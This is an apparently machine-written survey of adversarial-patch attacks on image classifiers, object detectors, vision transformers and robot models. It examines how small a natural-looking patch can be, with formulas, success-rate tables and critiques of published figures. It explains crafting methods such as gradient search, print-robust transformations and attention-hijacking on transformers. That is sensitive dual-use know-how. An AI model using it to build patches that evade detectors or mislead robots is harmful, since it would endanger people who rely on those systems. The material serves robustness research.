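# Size and natural appearance in adversarial patches: how small a natural-looking patch can be

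## What an adversarial patch is, and what "small" and "natural" mean

An adversarial patch is a small picture that, placed in a scene, makes an image-recognition model give a wrong answer about the whole scene. Most such patches look like coloured noise, and they have worked while covering about 2% of the image. Patches that people take for pictures of ordinary objects have needed more room. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), Doan, Xue and colleagues made patches that look like flowers and reported that these had to cover about 10% of the image. A version of their method that didn't keep the patches natural-looking needed only 2%. They left it to future research to shrink the patch while keeping it natural. The natural appearance may account for the whole fivefold difference, or part of it may come from how researchers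 made and tested the two kinds of patch. How small a natural-looking patch can be depends on which explanation is right.

The models discussed here are mostly image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture as a grid of numbers, score each class on a fixed list, and choose the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the photograph collection most patch researchers use for their tests, has 1,000 classes. Early attacks on these networks usually changed every pixel by an amount too slight for a person to see. In a patch attack, the attacker changes the pixels in one bounded region by any amount and leaves the rest of the picture alone. This is more practical in the physical world, because an attacker can easily print a sticker and put it on a table or a road sign but can rarely alter every pixel that a camera records.

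Attackers could already use natural-looking objects in backdoor attacks, also called Trojan attacks, in which they interfere with a model's training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later causes a wrong answer. Because the attacker creates this association, the trigger can be almost any object of almost any size, even a small flower. An adversarial patch is a trigger for a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker has to find a pattern that already causes the trained model to give a wrong answer, and so cannot freely choose its size and appearance.

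### How an attacker applies a patch and finds one

Putting a patch on an image takes one line of arithmetic:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the original image, p is the patch (laid out on a grid of the same size) and x' is the patched image that the model receives. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Methods that use this kind of masking differ in what they allow p to be. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used it for noise-like patches, Doan and colleagues used it for flower patches, and *IAP* (2025) used it for patches meant to be invisible.

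If a patch has to still work after being printed and photographed, the attacker adds a step. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) randomly rotate, rescale and position the patch before replacing the pixels underneath.

An attacker finds p by following the model's gradients. A neural network is a long chain of smooth arithmetic operations, so for any image one can compute how much a class score would rise or fall if a given pixel value rose slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each pixel value. Karmon and colleagues start with an empty patch, put it on an image and run the model. They then compute the gradients of two scores, one for the target class and one for the class that currently scores highest, and adjust the patch's values slightly to raise the first score and lower the second. If the patch has to be a displayable picture, they clip any value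 outside the range a real pixel can hold. They repeat these steps until the model outputs the target class with the confidence they want.

A patch made this way fits one image and one position. To get a patch that works elsewhere, the attacker draws a fresh photograph and a fresh position at every step, so that only changes that help on many images accumulate. Brown and colleagues state the goal as choosing the patch p that maximises the average of

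log Pr(target class | patched image)

over random images, positions and transformations. For the flower patches the gradient goes one stage further back. Doan and colleagues produce each flower with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the latent vector) into a realistic picture, and they adjust those numbers instead of the pixels.

In an unconstrained patch, whose pixels may take any values, the area determines how many numbers the attacker can adjust. A 32 by 32 pixel square with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and a 71 by 71 square has 15,123.

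### What "small" means

Patch area is the percentage of the image's pixels that the patch covers. Papers often give only the side length of a square patch in pixels, and converting that to a percentage requires the image size. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Karmon and colleagues used images of 299 by 299.

| Square patch | Image | Pixels covered | Patch area |
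|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 224 × 224 | 256 | 0.51% |
| 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 1,024 | 2.04% |
| 42 × 42 (Karmon and colleagues) | 299 × 299 | 1,764 | 1.97% |
| 71 × 71 | 224 × 224 | 5,041 | 10.05% |
| 112 × 112 | 224 × 224 | 12,544 | 25% |

*MRCert* (2026), a paper on defences that come with a proof, still gives patch size as a side length, 16 or 32 pixels on images of 224 by 224. A side length is of little use without the image size, because a patch of 11 by 11 pixels covers 11.8% of a 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10, another standard test collection, but only 0.24% of a 224 by 224 image.

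Side and area also shrink at different rates. Shrinking a patch from 10% to 2% of the image divides its area by five but its side by only about 2.2, so a flower at 2% would be a little under half as wide as one at 10%. Even careful authors sometimes confuse the two measures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), another defence with a proof, calls a 112 by 112 patch half of the image size, although it covers a quarter of the image's area.

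Limiting a patch's area does not determine its shape. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed 1% of a 224 by 224 image, about 502 pixels, can use anything from a strip one pixel wide across the whole image to a 22 by 22 square. A noise-like patch can in principle take any of these shapes, but a picture of a flower needs a more compact one. Doan and colleagues cut away the background around the flower, so the mask follows the outline of the petals. A round flower that just fits into a 71 by 71 square covers about 7.9% of the image, while the square covers 10%. A reported "patch size" may refer to either area.

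The figures so far give a patch's size as a share of the image, but much of the research on hiding people from object detectors (models that draw a box around each thing they find) uses its share of the object. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the side of the patch to a constant times the diagonal of the box around the person. If the constant is 0.2 and the person fills a box of 30 by 90 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, the patch is about 19 pixels wide and covers 13% of the box but only 0.7% of the image. If the person comes close enough to fill a box of 60 by 180, the patch still covers 13% of the box but now covers 2.9% of the image. Because a patch can be small by one measure and large by the other, the 10% and 2% in the opening paragraph can't be compared directly with detector results that use the share of the object.

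A third unit of patch size is the centimetre. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which tests printed patches against a detector, gives the width of the paper. The share of the image the patch covers then depends on the camera's position and, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes, on the viewing angle and any resizing before the image reaches the model. If the patch is placed on the object itself, a large enough piece of paper hides the object whatever is printed on it. *Breaking the Illusion* therefore repeated each measurement with a control patch of random noise, and accepted a result only if the detector was clearly more confident with the control in place.

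### Success rate and the attacker's demands

The area a patch needs depends on how often the patch has to work, so a figure such as 10% is incomplete on its own. How often a patch works is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test images on which it produces the result the attacker wants. The smallest workable area is the one at which this rate just reaches a chosen level, and a lower level allows a smaller patch.

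Researchers measure success differently. Karmon and colleagues report separately how often the model ranks the target class first and how often it gives that class at least 90% confidence. The choice of test images also affects the success rate. If any wrong answer counts as a success, images that the model would misclassify without the patch add to the rate unless the experimenter removes them beforehand. *IAP* defines its attack on images that the model classifies correctly without the patch.

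The attacker's goal can also be easy or hard. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so on ImageNet 999 answers count as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer. A patch that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, so the untargeted attack never needs more area at the same success rate. It usually needs less, partly because covering an important part of the object may be enough to cause a mistake but does not by itself favor a particular answer, such as "toaster".

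A universal patch works on almost any image. The idea goes back to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which used a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of a patch. A patch made for a single photograph can exploit its surroundings, such as a dog that the model already nearly classifies as a wolf. A universal patch has to outweigh almost any background with the same pixels, which is easier when it has more of them.

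The last condition is what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. For making a patch, the most important knowledge is the model's internal values, which the attacker needs to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. Some black-box attackers send the model images and observe its outputs. Others make the patch on their own models and hope that it also works on the target. Doan and colleagues use "black-box" in this second sense. A patch made this way has to rely on patterns that cause the same error in several networks. There are presumably fewer of these than patterns that fool a single network,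 and the attacker compensates with a larger patch.

Brown and colleagues attribute the size of their patches to these conditions combined. A patch that is universal, targeted and black-box, and that works at any position, has to be much larger than one that only has to cause some wrong answer on a single image, at a single position, in a known model. The areas of two patches are therefore comparable only if the attacks had to meet the same conditions.

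### What "natural" means

"Natural" has no fixed meaning in this field. Doan and colleagues concede that naturalism has no solid metric or definition. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes a naturalistic patch as one that blends into its surroundings and is hard to tell from the harmless things in the scene. This definition combines two properties that a patch can have separately. A sunflower on a stop sign, for example, is recognizable as a picture of a flower, but people would still notice it. *AdvScene* (2026) groups naturalness with stealth and camouflage, under designs that blend into the scene.

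For the 10% figure, a patch counts as natural if people take it for a picture of an ordinary object. Doan and colleagues chose flowers because a flower on a shirt or in someone's hair arouses no suspicion, though they admit that flowers will look out of place in some scenes. Vassilev and colleagues include this case when they write of trigger objects that are "imperceptible or innocuous to humans", since a flower is innocuous even though people can easily see it. Area has little effect on whether a patch passes this test. A larger flower is harder to overlook but still looks like a flower, and 32 by 32 pixels are enough to draw a recognisable one, as computer icons show. The difficulty at 2% is finding a flower that fits into so few pixels and also makes the model give the wrong answer.

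A patch can also be natural in the sense that it stays close to a picture chosen in advance. Brown and colleagues call such patches disguised or camouflaged. Formally, they require that no pixel value of the patch differ from the chosen picture by more than a limit ε. At ε = 0 the patch is the picture itself, and as ε grows it becomes an unconstrained patch. In practice they minimised the overall distance to a tie-dye pattern cut in the shape of a peace sign, so the chosen picture need not be a natural object. Area trades off directly against appearance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch covering 10% of the image with ε = 0.1 allows the same total change as one covering 2% with ε = 0.5. The two may not be equally effective, but the smaller one can differ from its picture five times as much at every pixel, and a difference that large leaves little of the disguise.

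The strictest meaning of "natural" is that nobody can tell the patch from the scene. *IAP*, short for "invisible adversarial patch", uses this meaning. Such a patch is judged against the part of the image it replaces, so the attacker has to know that image, and a universal patch of this kind is hard to imagine. Doan and colleagues describe blending universal patches into changing scenes as a separate problem, which they did not attempt. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, argues that in practice an attacker has to balance a patch's content, shape, size and placement, and that the result is inevitably conspicuous. A smaller patch is harder to notice when it stands out from its background. But a larger patch can be harder to notice when it is blended in, because the attacker can spread the same amount of change over more pixels and change each one less.

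## How success grows with area when appearance does not matter

An attacker who accepts a patch that looks like coloured noise can set every pixel freely, so noise patches show how much area an attack needs when appearance does not matter. Brown and colleagues measured this for universal, targeted patches that make a classifier label an image "toaster". They tested each of a range of patch sizes on 400 random ImageNet photographs, placing the patch at a random position in each. Karmon and colleagues read the resulting curve as showing that a patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time when the attacker knows the model, and that a disguised patch needs considerably more. The 10% is read from the graph because Brown and colleagues printed no numbers with the curve.

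The graph compares three ways of making the patch. Brown and colleagues trained one patch on a single model and tested it on the same model. They trained another jointly on five classifiers and averaged its success over the five. For the black-box version, they trained on four of these models and tested on the fifth. To check whether a large patch could succeed just by hiding the original object or showing the target, they also pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which does both. The photograph performed poorly, much worse than the trained patches.

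Brown and colleagues explain the effect by how image-classification tasks work. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label counts as correct, so a network must learn to detect the most prominent one. On this account, the patch determines the label because it is more prominent to the network than any real object.

### What counts as success at 2%

Karmon and colleagues reached 2% by dropping several of these requirements. Their patches did not have to survive printing, rotation or rescaling, and each had to work on only one model, Inception v3. In symbols, their aim of raising the target's score while lowering the leading one is to maximise

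M(target | x') − M(source | x')

Here M is a class score before the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The source is the class that the attacker wants the model to abandon. This is closely related to the log-probability that Brown and colleagues maximise, because by the definition of the softmax

log Pr(target | x') = M(target | x') − log Σ exp M(k | x')

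where the sum runs over all classes k. As long as the source class dominates, the sum is roughly exp M(source | x'), and the right-hand side becomes the difference that Karmon and colleagues use. They report that working with the raw scores speeds up the search. It probably doesn't explain a fivefold saving in area, and they themselves attribute the smaller patches to the relaxed requirements.

In their first experiment, Karmon and colleagues made a separate patch for each combination of image, target class and position, always near a corner so that the patch would rarely cover the main object. They let the patch take values that no real pixel can have, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. These patches often succeeded, but only in the exact place they were made for. When the researchers shifted a patch by one pixel, the model returned to the original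 class with high confidence. Moving a patch to another image also failed, unless they copied the surrounding strip of the old image with it.

For the second experiment they trained transferable patches on 100 images, and stopped when the model had given the target class at least 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes in this way, once with unrestricted values and once with values that a screen can display. They then put each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. All the patches in the two experiments cover 2% of the image, but the success rate ranges from 28% to 100%:

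| 2% patch | Target first, with at least 90% confidence | Target first | Any class except the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Transferable, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Transferable, displayable values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row describes a patch that could exist as a picture. Whether an area of 2% is enough for such a patch depends on which column is used to measure success. At that size, the patch makes the target the model's first choice about three times in four, but a system that acts only on confident answers would accept the wrong one in just over a quarter of cases. The patch does not reach the 90% success that Karmon and colleagues read off the earlier curve at 10% on any of the three measures. The 2% and 10% figures therefore reflect different success rates as well as different attacks,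 and the gap between them would be smaller if both patches had to work equally often.

The choice of target class makes nearly as much difference as the definition of success. With displayable patches, the average probability of the target "baseball" was above 0.9 for most kinds of original image, while that of "volcano" was usually below 0.2. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class with a distinctive local texture, such as the stitching on a ball, fits into a small square more easily than one that depends on its overall shape. The original image matters too, and on some images almost every patch failed. For pictures of academic gowns, the average probability was zero for 12 of the 14 targets. An average over all 14 is therefore a poor guide to how much area one particular target needs.

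Citations tend to omit these qualifications. For example, *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defences, cites *LaVAN* for the claim that patches covering 2% of the image cause targeted errors and transfer across arbitrary images and locations, but it gives no success rate.

Karmon and colleagues also doubted Brown and colleagues' explanation that a patch works by being prominent. They computed which pixels in the patched images would have to change to restore the original answer. If prominence were the explanation, the largest changes should have fallen inside the patch. For displayable patches, the top-ranked square of the image overlapped the patch in only about 5% of cases when they ranked squares by total change, and in under 1% when they ranked them by the largest single change. Gradients are an imperfect guide to what causes a network's answer, but this result is evidence against the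 prominence explanation, at least for Inception v3.

### Patches made for a single image

An attacker who makes a new patch for every image can succeed with smaller patches. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, both collections of grey images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. For each image, they chose a target from the classes the model considered least likely, tried every possible patch position, and counted a success if any position worked. On the digits, success rose from 19% with a patch covering 2.0% of the image to 45% at 4.6% and 80% at 8.2%. On the clothing, it rose from 27% at 2.0% to 60% at 4.6%.

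These rates look low for an attacker with so much freedom, probably because the images are small. A 2% patch has only 16 pixels here, each with one grey value, while on a 224 by 224 colour photograph it has 3,072 adjustable numbers. Position also mattered. On digits where a 6 by 6 patch could fool the model, it did so at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions, so an attacker who had to use a random position would have succeeded far less often.

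*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) applied the attack of Karmon and colleagues to ImageNet images that the models classified correctly, and counted any wrong answer as a success. One adversarial square of 16 by 16 pixels, 0.5% of the image, fooled the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images. Two squares fooled it on 59.3%, three on 77.1%, and four, which cover 2% of the image, on 87.2%. If each square had an independent 30.6% chance of success, two would succeed on about 52% of images and four on about 77%. The measured rates are higher, so the squares are more effective together than they would be as independent attempts.

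Patch position also affects attacks on ResNets trained on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) compared ways of choosing where to place a patch in images given to a ResNet-18. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels fooled the model on 18% of images when placed at random and on 27% when a segmentation model, which divides a picture into its objects, guided the placement. The paper gives the area of this patch as barely 2% of the image. That must be a mistake, since 100 pixels are 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image, and the same paper correctly gives 4.98% for a 50 by 50 patch. The 2% figure would make small patches seem much weaker than they are.

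### Object detectors

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, trained universal patches to remove every detection by YOLOv3, a widely used convolutional object detector. Their success rate is the average share of detections that survive a plain white patch but disappear when an adversarial patch of the same size is put in the same place on the same image. Objects that the patch merely covers therefore do not count.

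The patches came in seven sizes, from 20 by 20 to 140 by 140 pixels, on images of 416 by 416 pixels. Below 60 by 60 pixels (2.1% of the image), no patch removed more than half of the detections. At 100 by 100 pixels (5.78%), the share of detections removed passed 90%, and larger patches added little. The pattern is clear, but it comes from only eight test images.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues kept the 100 by 100 pixel size for their later experiments and used 5,000 images. A patch trained at the centre of the image had a success rate of 95% when tested there, but about 18% after a shift of as little as one pixel. Patches trained at random positions reached 73.5%. The rate fell to 56.1% when they also varied colour, rotation and size during training so that the patch could survive printing. Success on the same detector therefore ranged from about 18% to 95%, although the patch area was 5.78%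 in each case. Karmon and colleagues found the same sensitivity to shifts in their single-image patches on a classifier.

All these researchers fixed the size in advance. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, let the attack choose it. Their method, PatchBandit, sees only the detector's outputs, and it makes a new patch for each image. It begins with a small patch and repeats three steps:

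1. It picks a position, favouring places that resemble those where earlier attempts lowered the detector's confidence.
2. It tries random variations of the patch at that position and moves the pixel values towards the variations that worked best.
3. If the best result has not improved for a set number of rounds, it enlarges the patch to the next size.

The attack counts as a success when the confidence of the class that originally scored highest falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. On YOLOv5, it succeeded on 77.5% of images with a median patch area of 8.32%. On Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, it succeeded on 89.7% of images with a median patch area of 0.92%. On YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, it succeeded on 59.1% of images with a median patch area of 8.32%.

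MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not state whether their medians include failed attacks, in which the patch presumably grows large without result, but their growth curves suggest that they do. On YOLOv5, the attack had succeeded on 43 to 50% of all images by the time the patch was 80 pixels wide, or 3.70% of the image. That is more than half of the 77.5% on which it ever succeeded, so the median successful patch covered at most 3.70% of the image, less than half the published median of 8.32%. The published median corresponds to a patch 120 pixels wide, which fits a median over all images. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 3.70% for successful patches on YOLOS, again at the median.

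Other features of the experiment make the patches look more effective. Nothing stops a patch from covering the object, and the placement step steers patches towards objects because it takes into account how far a position overlaps the object's true box. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no blank-patch control like the one Pavlitskaya and colleagues used, so covering the object may account for some of the successes. A version that ignored the overlap did about as well (78.9% on YOLOv5), but it could also place the patch on the object. The 0.92% for Faster R-CNN also warrants caution, because the reported confidence drop for that detector is 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a drop of at least 0.25 for every success.

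The comparison with fixed sizes is easier to interpret. Patches of 3.70% succeeded on 48.2% of images for YOLOv5, 66.2% for Faster R-CNN and 36.0% for YOLOS. Patches of 14.79%, four times the area, succeeded on 71.1%, 79.6% and 55.4%. Quadrupling the area therefore added between 13 and 23 percentage points, and the larger patch still failed on many images.

### Very small patches on vision transformers

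The smallest effective patches in the literature work on vision transformers because of how these networks combine information. In a convolutional network, each unit computes its value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so a patch's influence spreads outwards gradually. ResNet-50 ends by averaging its features over a 7 by 7 grid, and a small patch in a corner strongly affects only a few of the 49 positions.

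A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that describes it. Many of these models add a class token, from which the last layer computes the answer. In every layer, each token collects information from all the others by a procedure called attention. The network computes three further lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token j gives to token i is

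exp(q_j · k_i / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_j · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all tokens m. The token then adds up the values of all tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

The exponential lets one token have far more influence than its share of the image area. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares, which together with the class token make 197 tokens. If all the scores q_j · k_i / √d are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%, which is also each square's share of the image. A token whose score exceeds the others by 5.3 gets half of the total weight, and one with a lead of 7.5 gets 90%. An attacker who controls one square can try to produce such a lead. If the class token then attends mainly to that square, the rest of the image has little influence on the classification.

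Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why a single key can draw attention from almost all queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the cluster of queries raises its score with all of them. Ordinary attacks make little use of this because the softmax is nearly flat where these networks usually operate. The part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards a high score between the patch's key and the queries before the softmax is applied.

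A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one token, was placed in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fell from 85.0% to 0.1%. On images of 384 by 384 pixels, where the same patch covers 0.17% of the image, a version of the model fell from 86.4% to 1.9%. ResNet-50 fell only from 80.6% to 49.0%. A well-tuned ordinary attack, without the attention term, already brought ViT-B down to 3.1%, so most of the drop did not depend on that term. The term mattered more on the larger images, where the ordinary attack left accuracy at 13.2%.

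They also shrank the patch below the size of a token. ViT-B classified 6.3% of images correctly with a patch of 12 by 12 pixels (0.29% of the image), 22.3% with 10 by 10 (0.20%) and 50.1% with 8 by 8 (0.13%). The curve of attack success against area has the same shape as for convolutional networks, but it rises at areas more than ten times smaller than the 2% of Karmon and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues found the same difference when they trained both kinds of network in the same way. One adversarial square fooled the transformer DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, twice the rate for ResNet-50, and two squares fooled it on 95.4%. Yet the transformer coped better with ordinary damage. When they corrupted 32 of the 196 squares (16% of the image) with effects such as noise or blur, it went wrong on 1.8% of images, against 3.7% for ResNet-50. The attention maps show that the transformer gives damaged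 squares little weight and adversarial squares a lot. Area alone therefore predicts very little about a patch's effect, since one adversarial square covering 0.5% of the image did far more harm than ordinary corruption covering 16%. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, put the adversarial square where the model's attention was already highest and also found transformers weaker than ResNets of similar size.

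The most direct evidence that a single token causes the damage comes from an attack on DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near one corner. In one version of the model, average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, dropped from 56.7 to 4.2. When they replaced the key of one token, out of at least 2,500, with the key that the unpatched image produces, average precision returned to 56.6. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop can't be explained by the patch covering objects.

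These results come from conditions that favor the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues made a new patch for each image, had full knowledge of the model and aligned the patch with the grid of tokens. A sticker in front of a camera would rarely line up so well. When they targeted one particular wrong class, a 0.5% patch succeeded on about 43% of images for ViT-B, close to the 38.9% for ResNet-50. On two smaller transformers, it succeeded almost every time. Gu and colleagues report that universal and black-box patches rarely succeed at 0.5%, so 2% remains the reference point for a universal patch.

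More recent work confirms that a small region can affect a whole transformer, but qualifies the explanation. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch mostly changed nearby labels in the convolutional networks, but also changed distant labels in the transformer. *DRIFT* (2026) measured attention in a model that steers a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A patch on 3.5% of the image tokens received 28 to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl", compared with 1.7% for the same region of the clean image. *TAPDreamer* (2026) studied robot models that also predict how a scene will develop. The largest effect came from joint changes in the attention weights and the values, so greater attention to the patch is only part of the mechanism in those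 models. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that these attacks need attention that spans all tokens. In some newer detectors, each token attends to only a few sampled positions, so an attacker needs a second patch to redirect the sampling.

The attacker's knowledge also still matters in attacks on robot models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a white-box attack had modest success with patches covering up to 1% of the image, and succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. An image generator made these patches, so their pixels were not entirely free. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested universal patches on a robot model other than the one used to make them. The robot still completed 61.5% of its tasks when the patch covered 5% of the image, 39.0% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a universal patch for an unfamiliar model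 again needed close to 10% of the image, as in 2017.

The table gives the main results and the conditions under which each patch had to work. "Per image" means the attacker made a new patch for every image.

| Method | Task | Universal? | Targeted? | Patch area | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, white-box | Classification | Yes | Yes | About 10% | About 90%, read from a graph |
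| Karmon and colleagues, displayable patch | Classification, Inception v3 | Yes | Yes | 2% | 74.1%; 28.3% with at least 90% confidence |
| McCoyd and colleagues | Classification, MNIST | Per image | Yes | 4.6% | 45% |
| Gu and colleagues | Classification, ResNet-50 | Per image | No | 0.5%; 2% | 30.6%; 87.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | Classification, DeiT-small | Per image | No | 0.5%; 2% | 61.5%; 100% |
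| Lovisotto and colleagues | Classification, ViT-B | Per image | No | 0.5% | Accuracy falls from 85.0% to 0.1% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Classification, ViT-B | Per image | Yes | 0.5% | About 43% |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues, eight images | Detection, YOLOv3 | Yes | All objects vanish | 5.78% | Over 90% of detections |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues, random positions | Detection, YOLOv3 | Yes | All objects vanish | 5.78% | 73.5% of detections |
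| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Detection, YOLOv5 | Per image | Top class vanishes | 8.32% (median) | 77.5% |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Detection, Faster R-CNN | Per image | Top class vanishes | 0.92% (median) | 89.7% |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Detection, YOLOS | Per image | Top class vanishes | 8.32% (median) | 59.1% |

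## Why a natural appearance costs attack strength

At equal area, the best natural-looking patch can't beat the best unconstrained one. An unconstrained patch may take any pixel values, including those of a flower, so an attacker who doesn't care about appearance can use every natural-looking patch and many others besides. If S(p) is the success rate of a patch p, then for any fixed area

max S(p) over natural-looking patches ≤ max S(p) over all patches

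The same reasoning applies to size. If a flower patch covering 5% of the image succeeds 90% of the time, then an unconstrained patch of that size can do at least as well, because it can take any appearance, including that flower's. So the smallest natural-looking patch that works can't be smaller than the smallest unconstrained one.

This holds only if both attackers work under the same conditions and the unconstrained attacker can use any outline the other can. If the unconstrained attacker must use a square noise patch, for example, the available patches don't strictly include a flower cut out along its petals.

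The argument doesn't establish how large the gap is. It could be close to zero, if some very effective patches happen to look like flowers, or it could be enormous. The argument also concerns the best possible patches, while experiments compare the best ones researchers found. A gradient search may produce a patch much weaker than the best possible one, so a noise patch from a poor search can be less effective than a flower patch from a good search.

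Natural-looking patches sometimes outperform noise patches. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) reports that the flower patches of Doan and colleagues had up to three times the success rate of the noise patches of Karmon and colleagues on the same images. The search for noise patches could also have produced the flowers' pixels, so a better search would have found patches at least as effective, provided that the outlines and conditions matched.

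In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) train a network to alter a starting picture so that it fools a classifier. When they rewarded the network only for fooling the classifier, the patches succeeded on 74 to 76% of images. When they added two terms that keep the patch close to the starting picture, success rose to between 98 and 99.99%. They conclude that the terms complement each other. But the terms don't affect whether a finished patch fools the classifier, so they can only have helped training find such patches. The size of the effect is also doubtful, because the paper gives a success rate of 99.89% in one table and 79.89% in another for what appears to be the same model, patch size and central placement.

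### A toy example

A hypothetical model shows how large the gap could be. The model multiplies each pixel value by a random weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The image is mid-grey, and the attacker can change any pixel in the patch by up to 0.5 in either direction. The attack succeeds if it shifts the total by 5.

With a free patch, the attacker raises every pixel whose weight is +1 and lowers every pixel whose weight is −1. Each pixel then contributes 0.5, so k pixels shift the total by 0.5k, and 10 pixels are enough.

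Now suppose the patch must have one uniform colour. All its pixels move the same way, so the positive and negative weights mostly cancel. The sum of k random signs is typically about √k in size, so the patch shifts the total by roughly 0.5√k. It needs about 100 pixels to shift the total by 5. The gap widens for larger shifts, since a shift of 50 takes 100 pixels with a free patch and about 10,000 with a uniform one.

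Most natural pictures fall somewhere between these extremes. If the attacker can divide the patch into g equal blocks and choose a colour for each, every block contributes about 0.5√(k/g), and the whole patch shifts the total by about

g · 0.5√(k/g) = 0.5√(gk)

Even a little freedom greatly reduces the area the attacker needs. A shift of 5 takes about 50 pixels with two blocks and about 25 with four.

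An attacker who can choose the patch's position may do even better. The weights under 10 neighbouring pixels all have the same sign in about one place out of 512. A 224 by 224 image has roughly 100 such places, where a uniform patch works as well as a free one. For 20 pixels, the odds fall to about one in 524,000, so this advantage quickly disappears as the patch grows. It also doesn't help if the patch has to work at a random position.

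### How many values the attacker can adjust

On a 224 by 224 image, an unconstrained patch has 3,072 adjustable values when it covers about 2% of the area and roughly 15,100 when it covers 10%. If the patch is a flower made with a generator, the attacker can adjust only the generator's latent vector. If that vector has 128 numbers, a common length, the attacker has 24 times fewer values to adjust than with an unconstrained patch at 2% and 118 times fewer at 10%. Enlarging the flower lets each latent number affect more pixels but doesn't add adjustable values.

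The toy formula gives a rough estimate of how large a natural-looking patch might need to be. Suppose each of 128 latent numbers set the colour of one block. To match a free patch with 3,072 values, the blocks would need about 3,072² / 128 = 73,728 values, or 24,576 pixels, which is 49% of the image. The flower patches of Doan and colleagues needed about 10%, so the formula greatly overestimates the area needed, even allowing for differences between the experiments.

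The likely reason is that a trained network's weights, unlike the random weights in the toy model, have learned to respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, which natural pictures are full of. Karmon and colleagues did not optimise for natural appearance, yet their displayable patches often contained fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class, and some looked like miniature versions of it. A search for the most effective pixels can therefore lead towards object-like pictures, which cannot happen in the toy model. This probably helps an attacker less when the picture and the target differ. Flower petals presumably raise the scores of flower classes such as "daisy", and an attacker who wants "toaster" has to overcome that.

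Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how success on real networks depends on the number of values an attacker can change. In their largest experiment, they took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. For each photograph they drew a random set of the 150,528 input values and let a gradient attack change only those, by a limited amount ε. They found that success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

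ε · (d / n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here d is the number of values the attacker can change and n is the number in the whole image. The number p determines how ε limits the changes. If p is infinite, ε limits the change to each value separately, q is 1, and success depends on ε · d/n. If p is 2, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and success depends on ε · √(d/n). The formula requires p to be greater than 1, and the experimental results did not fit it well at p = 1.

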